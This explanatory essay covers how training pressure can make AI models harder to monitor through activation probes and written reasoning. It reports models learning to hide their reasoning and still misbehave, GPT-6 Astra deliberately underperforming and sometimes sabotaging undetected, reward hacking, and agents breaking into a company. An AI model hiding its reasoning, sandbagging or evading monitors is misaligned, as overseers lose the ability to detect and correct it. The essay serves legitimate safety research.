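A probe's AUROC can also stay high while a monitor using the probe misses more toxic answers. Wehner and Fritz think that the penalty lowered the probe's scores for toxic and harmless text alike and left their order mostly unchanged. This keeps the AUROC high, but more toxic answers would score below the monitor's old threshold until someone lowered it.

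Their test is also an easy case for retraining probes. Anyone can recognise most toxic answers by reading them, so researchers can label new examples without difficulty, and developers have less need for a probe in the first place. After a model has trained against a lie detector, researchers would need to know which of its statements are lies before they could train a new detector.

### Written reasoning

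Written reasoning has been under this kind of pressure for longer. Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. If developers reward only the answer, the reasoning is a by-product, as a rustle is a by-product of foraging. The reasoning can therefore contain things the model has learned to leave out of its answers.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that a model's written reasoning often reveals when it is exploiting a flaw in its rewards, manipulating data, or only pretending to share its developers' goals. Some tasks are hard enough that a model cannot do them without writing down the steps, just as a mouse cannot feed without moving.

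The reasoning was never a complete record, though. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Researchers later showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned, so the reasoning may reveal more than these figures suggest.

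OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) summarises the company's finding that models penalised for "bad thoughts" in their reasoning could learn to hide their thinking and still misbehave. OpenAI therefore put no direct pressure on the reasoning of the two gpt-oss models. Penalising the reasoning turns it into a signal, because training then selects it for how it reads to the grader.

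Developers have since applied such pressure by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's discovery that some automated graders had seen the reasoning of models they were scoring. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed the reasoning of several Claude models in 8% of training episodes. OpenAI concluded that its own mistake probably had no substantial effect, because seeing the reasoning had not measurably changed the graders' scores and the models had stayed about as easy to monitor. OpenAI also repeated the training for one of the models, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on its measure.

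Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed, but it described a harmful effect that these checks could miss. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes for another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model revealed a desire for power in 0.1% of those episodes and the grader marked it down only there, the penalty would affect about 15 episodes in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake.) Because the training run was so large, even this might teach the model to stop mentioning the desire without changing the rest of its reasoning. Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the models had learned to suppress something of this kind.

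In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for training advanced models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include hiding models' step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that models don't learn to evade monitors that read it.

### Why Astra became harder to monitor

Earlier that month, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning reveals less than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. The decline also appears in tests without such instructions, according to the system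 card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The card calls the decline "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

OpenAI found Astra better aligned than Sol, so Astra has less misbehaviour to reveal. That alone would not make it harder to monitor, because the tests measure how much the reasoning reveals about the misbehaviour that does occur.

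The decline contrasts with earlier results. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning, at the scale developers then used, did not seem to make reasoning much less informative. OpenAI also considered it reassuring that reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their reasoning.

No one has shown that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Pachocki and colleagues studied two properties that should make a model harder to monitor. The first is its ability to solve problems without writing down its reasoning, which improved in models that were better at predicting text and with some design changes. The second is its ability to control its reasoning, which can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text from other models.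 They admit that these are imperfect proxies, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor.

Astra's design is another possible cause. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers several times, allowing more computation between written words. The safety experts Fortune interviewed worried less about the effect on Astra than about other companies taking the idea further.

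Hiding a model's reasoning from graders removes one kind of pressure on it but leaves others. A model that can solve a problem without written steps may write fewer of them whether or not anyone is monitoring it, just as a mouse that learned to feed without moving would stop rustling even if no owl had ever hunted by ear. Redwood also notes that rewarding answers can change the reasoning, and that models trained on the output of earlier models may inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor.

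Seeing a model's written reasoning can even make a monitor miss more violations. Exame reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an OpenAI model looked for violations in records of what Astra had done. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. By Good's theorem, the extra information should not have hurt an ideal receiver. The most likely explanation is that the reasoning made some violations look acceptable, but OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or a reason for the result.

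### Should developers train on internal evidence?

The main argument for using probes in training is that developers cannot always identify the behaviour they want from text alone. The Bird Labs organism and the model with no such goal gave the same denial, so a grader that saw only their answers would have rewarded both equally, whereas a reward based on a probe could have favoured the honest one. Wehner and Fritz mention work by Papadatos and Freedman in which penalising a probe's reading reduced sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

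The argument against it is that developers may lose the evidence they need to tell whether the training worked. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz named this use of interpretability tools "The Most Forbidden Technique". Wehner and Fritz also describe experiments by Cundy and Gleave in which training with lie detectors produced honesty or evasion, depending on the set-up.

Suppose a developer trains 100 models until a probe no longer flags any of them, and 60 have become honest while 40 still deceive. The probe now gives the same reading for every model, so it can't help the developer tell which are honest, just as an animal can't compare its rivals by a call they all give. A held-out probe that flags half of the deceptive models and none of the honest ones would flag 20. If the developer discards those models, 60 of the remaining 80 are honest, which raises the honest share from 60% to 75%.

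The held-out probe then flags none of the remaining models, so using it again will not help her choose among them. She could train new models and check those, but if she keeps changing her methods until the probe flags nothing, she has started to select against it too. How long a held-out probe stays informative therefore depends on how often developers act on its readings, as well as on whether those readings enter the reward.

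Held-out probes also need to make different mistakes from the probes used in training. Wehner and Fritz's ten probes weighted the activations quite differently, with an average similarity of 0.25, where 1 means two probes point in the same direction. But all ten had learned from labels from the same text classifier, so they could share its errors. A different kind of probe may help more. Wehner and Fritz report that Gupta and Jenner found simple linear probes vulnerable to evasion during reinforcement learning, while two more complex designs resisted it.

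Relying less on any one reading reduces the harm when that reading fails. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system that OpenAI uses on its advanced training runs. Activation probes look for suspicious patterns, other models examine the reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full record before a human steps in. A change in the model could affect both its activations and its written reasoning, so these layers are not fully independent.

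Developers can also train for informative evidence directly. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) rewards reasoning that carries information about the model's own output, without using a monitor or labels. The method was tested on three model organisms whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. This training turns the reasoning into a signal but rewards it for being informative, much as shared interests can keep animal signals honest. However, the reasoning could let a reader predict a false answer perfectly without revealing that the model knows it is false, so this reward does not guarantee honesty about motives.

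On this evidence, training against a probe makes the most sense when developers can check the result another way, as they can with code or toxic language. For a hidden goal, the probe may be the best evidence they have, and training on it would remove much of its value.

### What a developer can do that an owl cannot

Internal evidence need not be as fragile as comparisons with animals suggest. An owl that hunts by ear inevitably selects for quieter mice, because it eats the ones it hears. A developer who reads a model's activations does not change the model unless she or someone else acts on what she learns. She also chooses what training rewards, so she can keep a probe's readings out of the reward. By contrast, the robots in Mitri and colleagues' experiment could not follow another robot's light to food without adding to the selection pressure to hide that light.

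A developer can also undo some of what training has done. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that a monitor used to penalise cheating may fail to detect it later in training. They instead confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. In their experiments this could also prevent cheating that the monitor had missed, though they tried it only on small models with simple monitors.

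A developer can copy a model, freeze it and examine it again years later. Unlike a mouse population, which keeps evolving as owls' hearing improves, a saved model cannot adapt to a probe that researchers invent afterwards. Saved versions from different stages of training can also show when a probe began to fail. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 Instant repeatedly, whereas no one can rerun the evolution of mice without owls. Records of what models did can likewise be re-examined with new tools. According to Business Today, OpenAI replayed the activity of the agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and in the replay its new monitoring raised an alert more than 30 hours before the breach.

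Outsiders can also take part in this work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes agreements from November 2026 that give four organisations access to OpenAI resources such as saved model versions and training data. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions and whether the reasoning behind such subversion would be detectable. Mowshowitz objects that the agreements give less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

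A developer can control selection only to the extent that she knows what she is selecting. OpenAI did not learn that graders had seen its models' reasoning until it built a system to search past training runs for such mistakes. A developer also controls only her own models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, discussed how far the company would go with designs that make reasoning less legible. According to Fortune, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that others might go further even if OpenAI did not.
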